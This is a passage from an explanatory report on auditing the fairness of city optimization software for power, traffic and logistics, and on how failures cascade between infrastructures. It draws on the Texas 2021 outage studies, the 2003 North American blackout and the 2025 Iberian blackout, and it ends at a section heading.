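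A group can do better than its neighbors in every district and still do worse across the city. Suppose an auditor is concerned about a group that occupies half of a city's 2,000 homes. In the north, 320 of the group's 800 homes lose power (40%), as do 100 of the other 200 (50%). In the south, 20 of the group's 200 homes lose power (10%), as do 120 of the other 800 (15%). The group's rate is therefore 0.8 times that of other homes in the north and 0.67 times in the south. Across the city, though, 340 of the group's 1,000 homes lose power, compared with 220 of the other 1,000, which gives a ratio of 1.55. This happens because most of the group lives in the north, where most of the cuts fall.

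The city-wide figure is the right test if the optimizer chose to make its cuts in the north. If a broken cable had already forced the cuts there, the optimizer could only choose between homes in the north, and that district's figure is a fairer test of its decisions. Residents suffered the larger gap in either case. An auditor should fix the main baseline, window and boundary before seeing any results, then publish the alternatives beside them.

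### What separate audits miss

Suppose the auditors of power, buses and deliveries each identify the worst-served tenth of residents in a city of one million. If poor service from one is unrelated to poor service from the others, about 1,000 people are in all three groups (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1% of residents). If the same residents are worst served by all three services, 100,000 people are. Each service's own audit looks the same in both cases, with 100,000 people in the worst-served tenth and the same average hardship.

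The share of residents with at least one of these problems also changes, from 10% if the three groups coincide to 27.1% (1 − 0.9³) if they are independent. A council may well prefer to spread hardship more widely so that fewer people suffer all of it, but it can't tell from three separate audits whether the groups coincide or are independent.

Losses in traffic, energy and logistics are unlikely to be fully independent of one another. *A data-driven approach to quantify disparities in power outages* cites research in which communities with larger minority populations, lower earnings and fewer graduates had poorer access to urban infrastructure generally. Burdens can also accumulate over time, which an audit of any one event would miss. *Health Disparities and Climate Change* describes how Hurricane Harvey, COVID-19 and the 2021 winter storm struck the same Black communities in Houston within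 four years.

A joint audit requires knowing which problems fell on the same people, and district totals can give only a range for that overlap. If 40% of a district's households lose power and 40% lose their bus service, the share that lost both could be anything from zero to 40%. The range is narrower when the shares are large. Lee and colleagues report that in Harris County, which includes Houston, more than 90% of residents lost power during the storm and about 65% lost water, so at least about 55% must have lost both.

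Linking records by household would settle the question, but meter readings can reveal when someone is at home. An independent body, such as a statistics office, could receive each service's records by address, replace the addresses with codes, join the records and release only counts. It can protect people further by withholding small counts and adding a little random noise to the rest. However, if the office withholds every count below ten, the published table will omit a neighbourhood where eight people are in all three worst-served groups.

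Lee and colleagues had a similar problem. They could not get detailed outage records, so they inferred power cuts from falls in mobile-phone activity in data from the mapping company Mapbox. After Mapbox dropped small counts and added noise, more than half of the county's census tracts had too little recorded activity at night. The researchers therefore used only the hours from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., which probably excluded the coldest hours.

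Tallahassee gave researchers more access, providing household-level records under a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement protects residents and lets the analysis go ahead, but nobody outside it can check the results. A city might do better to let a second, independent team repeat the calculation under the same terms.

The auditor also needs to know what the software could have done instead. A log of actions shows that a feeder lost power at 6:10 p.m., but not whether the software could have cut a different one. The record must therefore include the sensor readings and forecasts at that moment, the weights and limits in force, the feasible alternatives, and any change an operator made. Without these, an operator's explanation is hard to test. Oncor, a Texas distribution company, told E&E News that technical factors determined where it cut power, and denied that wealthy Dallas neighbourhoods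 had kept theirs (*Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*). A list of the circuits Oncor could have disconnected each hour would help an auditor judge its account.

### What would have happened otherwise

A district may have long power cuts because of the optimizer's decisions or because its cables are old. To separate the two causes, the auditor has to compare what happened with what would have happened under an alternative, such as the old rules or the same system with different weights.

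The cheapest way to audit who gains and who loses is to replay a past evening in a simulator with different weights or a different controller. Auditors must first check that the simulator, given the decisions the system actually made, reproduces the delays and power cuts that followed in each district, not just on average.

*Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026) compares two ways of dividing a damaged network into five repair zones. One groups places by distance, and the other balances the zones for equity. Over 30 simulated days, the equity-based zones regained power at nearly the same pace. The distance-based plan left about 12% of load unserved at the end, more than the equity-based plan did. Balancing for equity did not reduce total service here, which is encouraging, although a plan designed only to restore the most load might have beaten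 both.

Shadow mode runs the new system on live data without letting it act. This can reveal a bias before it harms anyone, such as choosing the same three feeders on nine evenings out of ten. It is much less useful for showing the consequences of the system's decisions, because the real controller still determines what happens. If the shadow system would have held a green light for a bus at 5:00 but the real controller did not, the bus is still waiting at 5:01, and the shadow system's next decision starts from a queue that it would have cleared.

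In a staggered roll-out, the city introduces the system in some districts before others, ideally in random order. If average waits fall from 60 seconds to 50 in the first districts and from 60 to 56 in those still using the old system, the estimated effect is a cut of 6 seconds, because waits would have fallen by 4 seconds anyway. The auditor can then repeat the calculation for bus passengers, pedestrians or drivers on side roads. The evidence comes from real streets, so it includes how people respond to the system.

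Shared resources can bias this comparison. Suppose two districts on the same feeder each have to lose 2 MW. If the optimizer runs in only one district and moves 1 MW of its cuts to the other, the first loses 1 MW and the second loses 3 MW. The optimizer then seems to have saved 2 MW, although the total loss is still 4 MW. Each roll-out area therefore has to contain the whole feeder. For a joint optimizer, that might mean most of the city, so it may be more practical to switch the system on and off citywide on randomly chosen days. Even then, one day's decisions can affect the next day's results, because buses charged on one day carry their full batteries into the next.

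Outside testing relies on measurements that the operator doesn't control, such as satellite images, independent sensors or surveys. It doesn't need the operator's permission, and it is good at establishing who lost service but usually poor at explaining why. The largest outside test of deliberate power cuts took place in Texas.

### Who lost power in Texas

More than 4.5 million Texas customers lost power between 14 and 18 February 2021, largely because utilities cut supply to keep the grid from collapsing completely. Shah et al. (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, compared satellite images from those nights with images from the previous 13 months. After correcting for cloud, moonlight and snow, they looked for squares about 450 metres wide that had become unusually dark, and matched them to census areas that typically have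 fewer than 2,000 residents.

In the fifth of areas with the largest minority share, 33% of people lost power, compared with 18 to 19% in predominantly white areas. The share barely varied by income, at 22 to 24% in every fifth. In a regression that combined income, ethnicity and location, the predicted chance of losing power was 70 to 80% in the wealthiest areas with large minority populations and 30 to 35% in the wealthiest white ones, but it hardly varied with ethnicity in poor areas. Texas law gives priority to areas with hospitals, fire stations and similar facilities, but this lowered the chance of losing power by only about 16%, too little to explain the gap.

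The method's estimates agreed well with other records. Across 51 Austin postcodes, they had a correlation of 0.94 with the utility's own count. In Houston, the method was compared with more than 10,000 voltage sensors run by a separate company. There, 89% of the places it marked as dark had an outage, but it missed about a quarter of the places that lost power. These misses don't distort a disparity ratio if the share missed is the same in every group. Shah et al. found no link between their errors and minority population, but they could check this only by county, so some bias between neighbourhoods is still possible.

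Estimates of the gap vary by source and method. An early analysis by the same research initiative, announced by UMass Amherst, put high-minority areas at four times the risk of white ones. The 2023 paper puts the figure at 1.5 to 3 times. Shah et al. also cite a University of Houston survey in which 72% of Black and Latino respondents had lost power, against 66% of white respondents, a ratio of 1.09. This ratio is probably lower largely because the survey counted anyone who had lost power at all, so twenty minutes counted the same as three days. A satellite that passes once a night is much more likely to catch a long outage than a short one.

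Lee and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that poorer areas suffered more. Phone activity almost vanished in 106 of Harris County's 786 census tracts, where median household income was $40,853, compared with $56,429 for the county. But phone activity can also fall because people have left or have nowhere to charge their phones, and a tract with few phones could have dropped below Mapbox's minimum count and appeared to lose all activity. Shah et al. measured power supply more directly, but across all of Texas, and income may have mattered in Houston without mattering statewide.

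*Power Outage and Environmental Justice in Winter Storm Uri* shows how such findings can change with the choice of boundaries. It correlates satellite-detected outages with 14 social measures, first across 126 counties hit by the storm and then across 4,182 census tracts. Areas with newer buildings had more outages at county level but not at tract level, while unemployment and house prices correlated with outages only at tract level. With 28 tests and the usual 5% threshold, one or two would look significant by chance. Only the link with the Hispanic share of the population appeared at both levels. It is too strong to dismiss as chance, but at tract level it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in outages.

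The evidence for an ethnic gap in the Texas cuts is therefore strong, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and the evidence on income conflicts. None of these studies can show whether utilities chose badly or had few circuits left to choose from. Determining that would require the utilities' own records.

### How long people wait for repairs

In *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages* (2023), Ganz, Duan and Ji studied 588 counties in the south-eastern United States after eight hurricanes. They timed each outage from its peak until fewer than 5% of customers lacked power, and controlled for the size of the outage, wind, flood risk, population and conditions in neighbouring counties. For each tenth that a county moved up a federal index of socioeconomic vulnerability, which covers poverty, housing costs, education and health insurance,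 its outage lasted about 170 minutes (6.1%) longer.

The study then used its model to predict how long outages would have lasted if every county had average socioeconomic vulnerability. Over all eight storms, 101 counties would have had at least six fewer hours without power, and 89 would have had at least six more. This prediction changes socioeconomic vulnerability, so it doesn't show what would have happened if repair crews had worked in a different order, which a city would want to know before changing its rules.

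The order of repairs is still a plausible cause. US utilities usually restore critical facilities first, then businesses, then the most households in the shortest time. Income is not a criterion, but poorer communities tend to be further from business centres and have weaker infrastructure. An optimizer set to restore the most homes per hour would apply the same rule more exactly.

The link was positive in seven of the eight storms, but statistically clear in only two. The index's measures of ethnicity, household type and housing showed no clear relationship with duration. Ganz and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove there is none, because county figures don't show differences between neighbourhoods.

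Using neighbourhood data, Lim and colleagues found almost the reverse pattern in who lost power. A rise of ten percentile points on the minority index went with a 3.5-point higher chance of an outage, while greater socioeconomic vulnerability went with a slightly lower chance. Controlling for trees and paved surfaces reduced the 3.5 points to 0.7, so much of the gap is tied to how urban a neighbourhood is. Among neighbourhoods that lost power, recovery was slower where more people lived in crowded housing or mobile homes, or had no car. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because losing power and waiting for its return are different harms. A utility would reduce the first with stronger cables and the second by changing the order of repairs.

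In New York City, outages caused by rain between 2017 and 2020 lasted an average of 12.4 hours in the most vulnerable neighbourhoods and 7.7 in the least vulnerable, according to a study cited in *Optimized Renewable Energy Planning MDP for Socially-Equitable Electricity Coverage in the US* (2025). The ratio is 1.6, but unlike Ganz and colleagues' analysis, it does not control for the severity of the weather.

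### Delay on side roads

Traffic signals that maximize flow tend to favour the road with the most traffic. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) simulated five junctions along a main road in Esslingen, Germany, using traffic from a weekday afternoon peak. It compared a fixed cycle with "max-pressure", which responds to queues, and with an imitation of SCOOT and SCATS, two commercial systems that together control more than 60,000 junctions. The study used an imitation because the companies keep the details secret. It also tested a version that takes accumulated waiting time into account. All were tuned for the lowest average delay. The last column below divides the side-road figure by the main-road figure.

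| Controller | Median delay, main road (seconds) | Median delay, side roads (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOT/SCATS imitation | 115 | 138 | 1.19 |
| Imitation with waiting time added | 98 | 129 | 1.32 |
| Max-pressure | 133 | 164 | 1.24 |
| Fixed cycle | 318 | 338 | 1.06 |

Drivers from side roads waited longer under every controller. The fixed cycle had the ratio closest to 1, but everybody had more than twice the delay. An auditor who reported only the ratio would recommend it. Adding waiting time shortened the median delay for both groups but widened the gap, because the main road gained more. Whether that is fairer depends on whether the city cares more about the gap or about the people who wait longest.

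Riehl and colleagues conclude that this version reduces discrimination against side roads. In their figures, the gap in average delay does shrink, from 6 seconds to 2, but delay rises for both groups, to 143 and 144 seconds. The paper also gives an overall average of 114 seconds for the same controller. An average can't be lower than both of its parts, so the two sets of figures must cover different trips or runs. A published audit would need to resolve this discrepancy before anyone acted on the audit.

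The baseline matters here as well. Under the SCOOT/SCATS imitation, the longest delay was about the same for both groups, at 661 seconds for the main road and 639 for the side roads. Per kilometre travelled, it was 2,739 seconds for the main road and 5,052 for the side roads, which raises the ratio of side-road to main-road delay from 0.97 to 1.84. Long waits on very short trips can produce a figure like that. Riehl and colleagues call for comparisons with real deployments. The simulation also leaves out pedestrians' delay, which would be among the first things to add.

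### Publishing the result and requiring a change

Algorithm registers are the best-known attempt to make city software public. Amsterdam and Helsinki set up the first ones, and Amsterdam's became the model for a national Dutch register, according to NL Digital Government, a government information site. TheMayor.eu reported that Amsterdam's register began with three algorithms. One checked parked cars against a payment database, and another sorted residents' reports of things needing repair.

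Each entry in the national register, on the government site Overheid.nl, describes an algorithm and lists its category, whether it is in use and which impact assessment it has had. Entries don't include results for different groups of residents, so someone in the eastern districts could learn that the city uses an optimizer, but not whether it cuts their power more often than other people's.

The registers also depend on cities knowing what software they use. When the digital rights group Bits of Freedom asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for documents about their algorithms, only Nijmegen supplied them within the legal limit of four weeks. The group's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025) describes the inventories as poor and calls for compulsory registration of high-impact algorithms, which Dutch law did not then require. Wray (2022)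 had already reported in *Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency* that the leading cities faced significant obstacles.

Cath and Jansen make a more basic objection in *Dutch Comfort*, a reply to an article that praised the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers. They argue that treating registers as a way of governing AI encourages "ethics theater", because it makes the systems seem normal while leaving aside the politics of using them. That criticism is fair if a register is all a city has. But a complete register would still save an auditor months of work by identifying the system, its owner and its earlier assessments. A city could add to each entry the disparity ratios, the amount of harm behind them, the baseline and boundaries, and the date of the next audit.

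Publishing audit results does not oblige anyone to act on them, so a city could decide before launch which results require a response. For example, if a group's ratio exceeds 1.25 in two successive audits and chance is an unlikely explanation, the operator could have 60 days to propose new settings, which the council would then vote on. These figures are illustrative, and a council might reasonably set a stricter limit for power cuts than for delays at junctions. Setting the limit in advance stops the operator from arguing afterwards that the gap is too small to matter.

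The response should depend on the cause. If a replay with different weights would have spared the eastern districts, the city can change the weights or cap the gap. If every feasible plan would have cut them off, the cables are the problem, and changing the software settings will not help. An operator can lower a ratio by treating everyone else worse, as happened under the fixed cycle in Esslingen, so the city should require the harm to the worst-served group itself to fall.

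## How failures spread from one service to another

A failure in one service can stop another that has no fault of its own, as when a power cut turns off traffic signals. How far the failure spreads depends on what each service needs from the others and on what the people in charge know while it is happening. Official investigations recorded both in detail after large power failures in North America in 2003, Texas in 2021, and Spain and Portugal in 2025. No joint optimizer was running during any of these failures, so we can only infer what one would have done with the same data.

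### Four kinds of dependency

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts the links between infrastructures into four kinds. A service has a physical dependency when it needs something another service produces, such as electricity for a bus charger, and an informational dependency, which the paper calls "cyber", when it needs data or commands. One of its examples of a disruption that spread is the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite, which cut off service to most pagers in the United States, including many that hospitals used to call doctors.

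Systems have a geographic dependency when they share a location. A fire in a tunnel can destroy a power cable and a data cable together, even if neither needs the other to work. The last kind, logical dependency, covers every other link and usually runs through rules, markets or people's decisions. In a city, it is often organizational. For example, if a depot may not resume charging until the utility's control room approves, it depends on the staff there even after the power returns. According to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber links and pay less attention to geographic and logical ones.

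A single traffic signal can depend on other services in four ways. It needs electricity and timing data, it may share a roadside cabinet with other equipment, and after a fault it has to wait its turn for a repair crew. A backup battery protects it only against the loss of electricity. A joint optimizer makes services depend on each other's data where they didn't before, so a faulty meter at a substation could change the routes of delivery vans.

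### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents the best-known model of a failure passing back and forth between two networks. Each node in one network has a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected group of working nodes in its own network.

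A small example has six substations and six control nodes, each set numbered 1 to 6. Substation 1 powers control node 1, which operates substation 1, and the other pairs work the same way. Lines connect substations 1–2, 1–3, 3–4, 3–5 and 5–6. Data links connect control nodes 1–4, 2–3, 2–4, 4–5 and 4–6. A node with no working neighbour fails. The cascade begins when substation 1 breaks down.

| Step | What fails | Why | Still working in that network |
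|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Substations 1 and 2 | 1 breaks down, and 2 was connected only through it | Substations 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | Control nodes 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 lose power, and 3 was connected only through 2 | Control nodes 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | Substations 3 and 4 | 3 loses its control node, and 4 was connected only through 3 | Substations 5, 6 |
| 4 | Control nodes 4, 5 and 6 | 4 loses power, and 5 and 6 were connected only through it | None |
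| 5 | Substations 5 and 6 | They lose their control nodes | None |

If the substations could run without the control nodes, the same breakdown would have ended at step 1, with four of the six substations still working. Adding one data link between control nodes 3 and 4 would also have saved those four substations and their partner control nodes, because control node 3 would have survived step 2. Each network would then have lost a third of its nodes instead of all of them. Letting substation 3 run without its control node would also have stopped the cascade, but one more control node would have failed.

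The same thing happens in large networks. Suppose that links are placed at random, that each node has *k* of them on average, and that a share *p* of the nodes survives the initial failure. The share still working at the end, *S*, is then a solution of one of these equations:

one network alone: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))

two networks that need each other: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))²

The part in brackets is the chance that a node connects to the main working group. The second equation squares it because a pair of partners needs that connection in both networks. With four links per node, a single network shrinks gradually and falls apart completely only when 75% of its nodes have failed. The coupled networks collapse when about 39% have failed, and the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31% to practically zero.

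The collapse is abrupt because, near that point, each round of losses disconnects enough nodes to cause another round in the other network, and the networks cannot settle at a smaller size. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, contrasts this with the continuous decline of an isolated network. If real services behaved this way, a city's performance figures could look tolerable until shortly before everything stopped.

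Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a design that protects a single network can make two networks more fragile when they depend on each other. A single network in which a few hubs have very many links withstands random failures well, because most failures miss the hubs. But when two such networks are interdependent, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other.

### When links reduce the risk

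The model treats a power grid as a set of points that are either connected or not. Real electricity follows physical laws, and a substation can often run for some time without instructions. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) compares simple models of connection with models that represent how cascades develop in real power systems.

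The grid on its own turned out to be much more vulnerable than a model in which failure spreads by contagion. Contagion passes from neighbour to neighbour, but when a line fails, its power moves onto all the remaining paths at once and can overload a line some distance away.

The result reversed when Korkali and colleagues connected the grid to a communication network. In all but the most extreme of their physical models, more links between the two made the grid less vulnerable, because communication lets operators detect and relieve overloads. More links made the grid more vulnerable in the extreme case, where losing a communication node immediately caused a failure in the grid. Buldyrev and colleagues start from a similar assumption.

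*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) studied power grids that can pass load to each other and found that connecting them reduces the risk of large cascades only up to a point. In one simulation, raising the measure of interconnection from 0.0005 to 0.075 reduced one grid's chance of a very large cascade by 70%, because the other grid could absorb some of the extra load. Beyond a certain level, more links increased the danger because they gave cascades from the neighbouring grid more ways to spread. They also added capacity, which allowed the system to carry more load and so have larger failures.

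These models disagree largely because each defines "link" differently. In Buldyrev's model, a node cannot work without its links. In Korkali's, links mostly carry information that helps people respond, and in the load study they carry surplus load away. A city will therefore learn little about its risk by counting the connections between its services. It needs to ask what each service does in the first minute, hour and day after a connection breaks.

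### Ohio, August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to northern Ohio, where operators at the utility FirstEnergy didn't know their alarms had stopped working.

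The alarm program stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn that the alarm system had failed. At 2:41 the server hosting the alarm program failed. The system automatically moved the server's programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed within 3 seconds, at times took up to 59 seconds. Many of the control room's paper charts kept scrolling but drew flat lines because the pens had stopped at the last valid measurement.

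The servers automatically paged the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server and at 3:08 believed they had fixed it. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was running normally, and did not report the problem to the computer staff until 3:42.

The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been able to warn them. Its state estimator, which calculates the grid's condition from measurements, had given poor results since 12:15 because its data did not show that one line was out of service. An analyst corrected this at about 1:00 but forgot to turn the program's automatic schedule back on before going to lunch. By the time staff noticed, at about 2:40, a second line had failed and the program had not recorded it. The estimator returned to full operation at 4:04, two minutes before the main cascade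 began.

Meanwhile, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines had failed after touching overgrown trees. The first failed at 3:05, when it was carrying only 44% of its rated load. The second failed at 3:32, at 88%. Its power moved onto the remaining lines and pushed one of them, Star–South Canton, from about 82% of its normal rating to 120%. That was within its emergency rating, but the line touched a tree at 3:41 and failed too. At 4:05:57 another major line, Sammis–Star, disconnected, and over about the next six minutes the north-eastern grid broke into separate islands.

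The information FirstEnergy's operators needed was available throughout. Their system was still collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP, a neighbouring utility. AEP called at 2:32 to report that the Star–South Canton line had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. MISO received signals from the circuit breakers on the first line to fail, but its software did not link breakers to the lines they controlled, and its staff found the failure only that evening, in a log.

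The automatic switch to the backup server made matters worse by carrying the fault to that server too. Operators trusted outdated screens and so rejected correct reports from outside, which did more damage. AEP asked for a 350 MW reduction in power trades to help, but later analysis showed this would have had little effect. The overloaded line mainly served local customers, so only cutting load around Cleveland and Akron could have relieved it.

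The Task Force simulated cutting 500 MW of load there before 3:41. This lowered the load on the critical line from 91% to 87% of its emergency rating, and cutting another 500 MW lowered it to 81%. That might not have prevented the Star–South Canton line from touching the tree, but according to the simulation, load shedding would have kept Sammis–Star in service.

A joint optimizer reading the raw measurements would probably have detected the first lost line at 3:05, an hour before the cascade. It could have calculated what would happen if another line failed, and reduced flexible demand such as vehicle charging before it had to cut anyone off. Of the three events, this is the strongest case for an automatic system, because the data were good and there was time to act on them.

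The advantage disappears if the optimizer relies for grid data on a program like MISO's estimator, which was out of service for most of the afternoon because two line reports were missing. Readings frozen at an earlier value would be worse. If they showed spare capacity, the optimizer might start charging buses on a grid that had none, and the readings would not show the damage. The optimizer would also have had no data about the trees, so it would have treated a line at 44% of its rating as able to carry more power.

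NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, took a similar view of the trees and the alarm program in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It wrote that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose" and attributed the blackout to what organisations and people had done or failed to do.

### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, Texas grid operators knew they had an emergency and cut power to some customers to save the grid. The cuts also reduced the grid's fuel supply, because gas-fired power stations need gas, and the equipment that processes and moves gas often needs electricity. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint inquiry by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, describes how the gas and electricity systems weakened each other.

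Between 8 and 13 February, freezing weather began to reduce production at gas wells and disable generators, including wind turbines. The shortage grew over the next two days. Just after midnight on 15 February, the frequency of the Texas grid fell because generators could not keep up with demand. ERCOT, which operates the grid, ordered utilities to disconnect customers. ERCOT and two neighbouring grid operators eventually cut a combined 23,418 MW of demand, the largest controlled power cut in US history.

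Some of the circuits that lost power supplied gas facilities. Those facilities then delivered less gas, which left some power stations with less fuel and worsened the grid's power shortage. The cuts cannot have started the crisis, because gas production had already been falling for days, but they added to it.

A simple calculation shows how much such a loop can add. Suppose the grid is short by *D* megawatts, and that every megawatt cut from customers also removes enough gas to lose *g* megawatts of generation. Replacing that lost generation requires another cut of *gD*, which leads to another of *g*²*D*, and so on. The total is:

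*D* + *gD* + *g*²*D* + … = *D* / (1 − *g*)

If the initial shortage is 1,000 MW, the total cut is 1,250 MW when *g* is 0.2 and 2,000 MW when *g* is 0.5. If *g* reaches 1, cutting customers off never closes the gap. These values are only illustrations, but they show why the choice of circuits can matter as much as the size of the cut.

ERCOT could see the grid's frequency and which generators had stopped. It decided how much power to cut, and local utilities chose which circuits to shut off. Many utilities did not know which circuits fed gas equipment, because the equipment's owners had never registered it as critical. The knowledge that would have kept *g* low was spread among companies in two industries. The operators also had trouble rotating the cuts, so sites that lost power could stay without it for longer than planned.

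A joint optimizer with a map of these links could probably have weakened the loop. For example, a gas compressor might use 5 MW and keep a 200 MW power station supplied. An optimizer whose model includes this connection would make the compressor one of the last loads it cuts. Without the connection, it would rank the compressor's circuit among the best to cut because it serves hardly any households, and would lose 200 MW of generation to save 5 MW. A model built from the data the utilities had that night would have lacked such connections, so the optimizer would have made the same mistake on every similar circuit in its area.

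The controller might not have learned from the mistake either. Pipelines hold some gas, so the power station could keep running for a while after the compressor stopped. A controller that judged each action by its results over the next few minutes would record a successful cut of 5 MW and treat the loss of 200 MW later that night as a separate event.

Even a perfect map would have had a limited effect. Software could have kept compressors running and shared the remaining power differently, but it could not have thawed frozen wells. For more than two days from the morning of 15 February, ERCOT had an average of 34,000 MW of generation out of action, equal to nearly half its highest winter demand on record. At least 210 people died, most in connection with the power cuts. FERC and NERC count the event as the fourth time in ten years that cold weather had endangered the grid.

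### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Operators in Texas had hours to respond to a power shortage, but when the voltage rose too high in Spain and Portugal, the grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds. More than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the association of European grid operators, calls the blackout the first event of its kind in the European power system.

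The cascade depended on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment such as coils without, on average, doing any work. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A transmission line mostly absorbs reactive power when it carries a lot of current but can become a net producer when it carries little, so voltage tends to rise on lightly loaded lines. Reactive power also travels poorly, so equipment has to control voltage near the problem.

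The grid oscillated twice in the half hour before the blackout, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators reconnected lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations stopped, but each measure also raised the voltage. The operators had also switched the direct-current link to France to a constant flow, so it would keep exporting even if Spanish generators failed.

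The times and quantities in the table come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, and from Bialek's account.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, smaller ones lose 208 MW, and net demand on local grids rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
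| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, completing the separation |

The three groups of disconnections that began at 12:32:57 removed 2,010 MW in about 21 seconds. Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so losing them also removed absorption. If a plant absorbs 1 unit for every 10 MW it produces, losing 2,010 MW of such plants removes 201 units of absorption. The lines were also carrying less power, so they absorbed less reactive power. Both effects raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect. Power Magazine's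 *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW that day, so a shortage of generation did not start the collapse.

Spain had other ways to hold the voltage down, but they were too weak or too slow. Some conventional power stations delivered less than 75% of the reactive power absorption that the operator asked for, and faced no financial penalty. At 12:32 about 58% of shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time. According to *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026), the final report found that manual voltage control was too slow in the last 38 seconds and that only automatic, dynamic control could have limited the voltage rise.

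Sources differ on how much to blame the measures taken against the oscillations. Bialek writes that the measures raised voltage significantly and led to the disconnections. ENTSO-E notes that they worked and that voltages stayed within the operating range, and Power Magazine reports that voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts by 12:32. The measures seem to have reduced the safety margin and used up reactors that the operators needed ten minutes later, but the final rise in voltage began with the drop in output after 12:32.

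As generators disconnected, the frequency fell, and automatic emergency load shedding cut customers off. This is the right response to a shortage, but here it removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and further reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose even more. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

The control room's data gave operators little warning. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, and transmission voltages were still below that limit when the plants disconnected. Some plants' protective devices were set to disconnect them at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Operators also couldn't see most of the rooftop solar panels, which disconnected as the voltage rose. In Portugal, where larger renewable plants help control voltage, no generators disconnected until Spain's collapse spread there through the shared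 grid.

The last 90 seconds would have been too short for a joint optimizer to act, and one that recalculated every five minutes could have missed the entire cascade. Equipment that responds to local voltage within a fraction of a second would have been more useful than any central plan. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) supports this with simulations of a method for choosing fast reactive-power actions. In several test networks, the method prevented further disconnections in every case it classified as preventable.

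The optimizer would have had a better opportunity between 12:22 and 12:32. A program that handled oscillations and voltage together might have reconnected the reactors as soon as the oscillations ended. But the voltage was within its limits, and nobody had given the control room the true settings at which plants would disconnect. With only that information, an optimizer that penalized unnecessary switching could reasonably have left the reactors off.

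A city's optimizer could also have made the voltage rise faster. ENTSO-E found that rapid changes in the output of plants with a fixed proportion of reactive power can affect the voltage about as much as switching large equipment. If the optimizer had detected the falling frequency and paused thousands of vehicle chargers at once, it would have helped with the shortage but also reduced the load on the lines, just as the load shedding did. Separate depots would probably have reacted at slightly different times, or not at all, which would have spread out the effect.

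The blackout also disrupted railways, traffic signals and telecommunications across much of Spain and Portugal. The telecommunications failures then slowed the return of power, because some local grid companies and generators had lost their voice links with the people coordinating the restart. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this kind of mutual dependency, though in this case the main grid operators' own communication systems kept working and the loop delayed recovery without causing a second collapse. Portugal restored its grid by 12:22 a.m. and Spain by about 4:00 a.m. A joint optimizer that used public telecommunications would have lost contact with its chargers and signals for part of that night, when the city most needed to decide what to reconnect first.

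## What happens when everything depends on one platform

In Ohio, Texas and Spain, one failure led to the next. In a common-mode failure, by contrast, many units fail at once because they share a component, a controller or a support desk. This can happen even if the units don't affect one another, so cutting the links between them does not prevent it.

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless taxis and each is stuck 1% of the time, so 10 are stuck on average. If they get stuck independently, the chance of finding more than 25 stuck at any one moment is less than 1 in 10,000. Now suppose they get stuck only when a server they all use is down, which is also 1% of the time. The average is still 10, but all 1,000 are stuck for one hour in every 100 and none are stuck the rest of the time. A recovery crew that can move 25 taxis is more than adequate in the first case and almost useless in the second,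 yet a safety report that gave only the average would be the same for both.

A joint optimizer would be this kind of shared part for a whole city. None exists yet, so the closest evidence of how one might fail comes from taxi fleets and a government data centre.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

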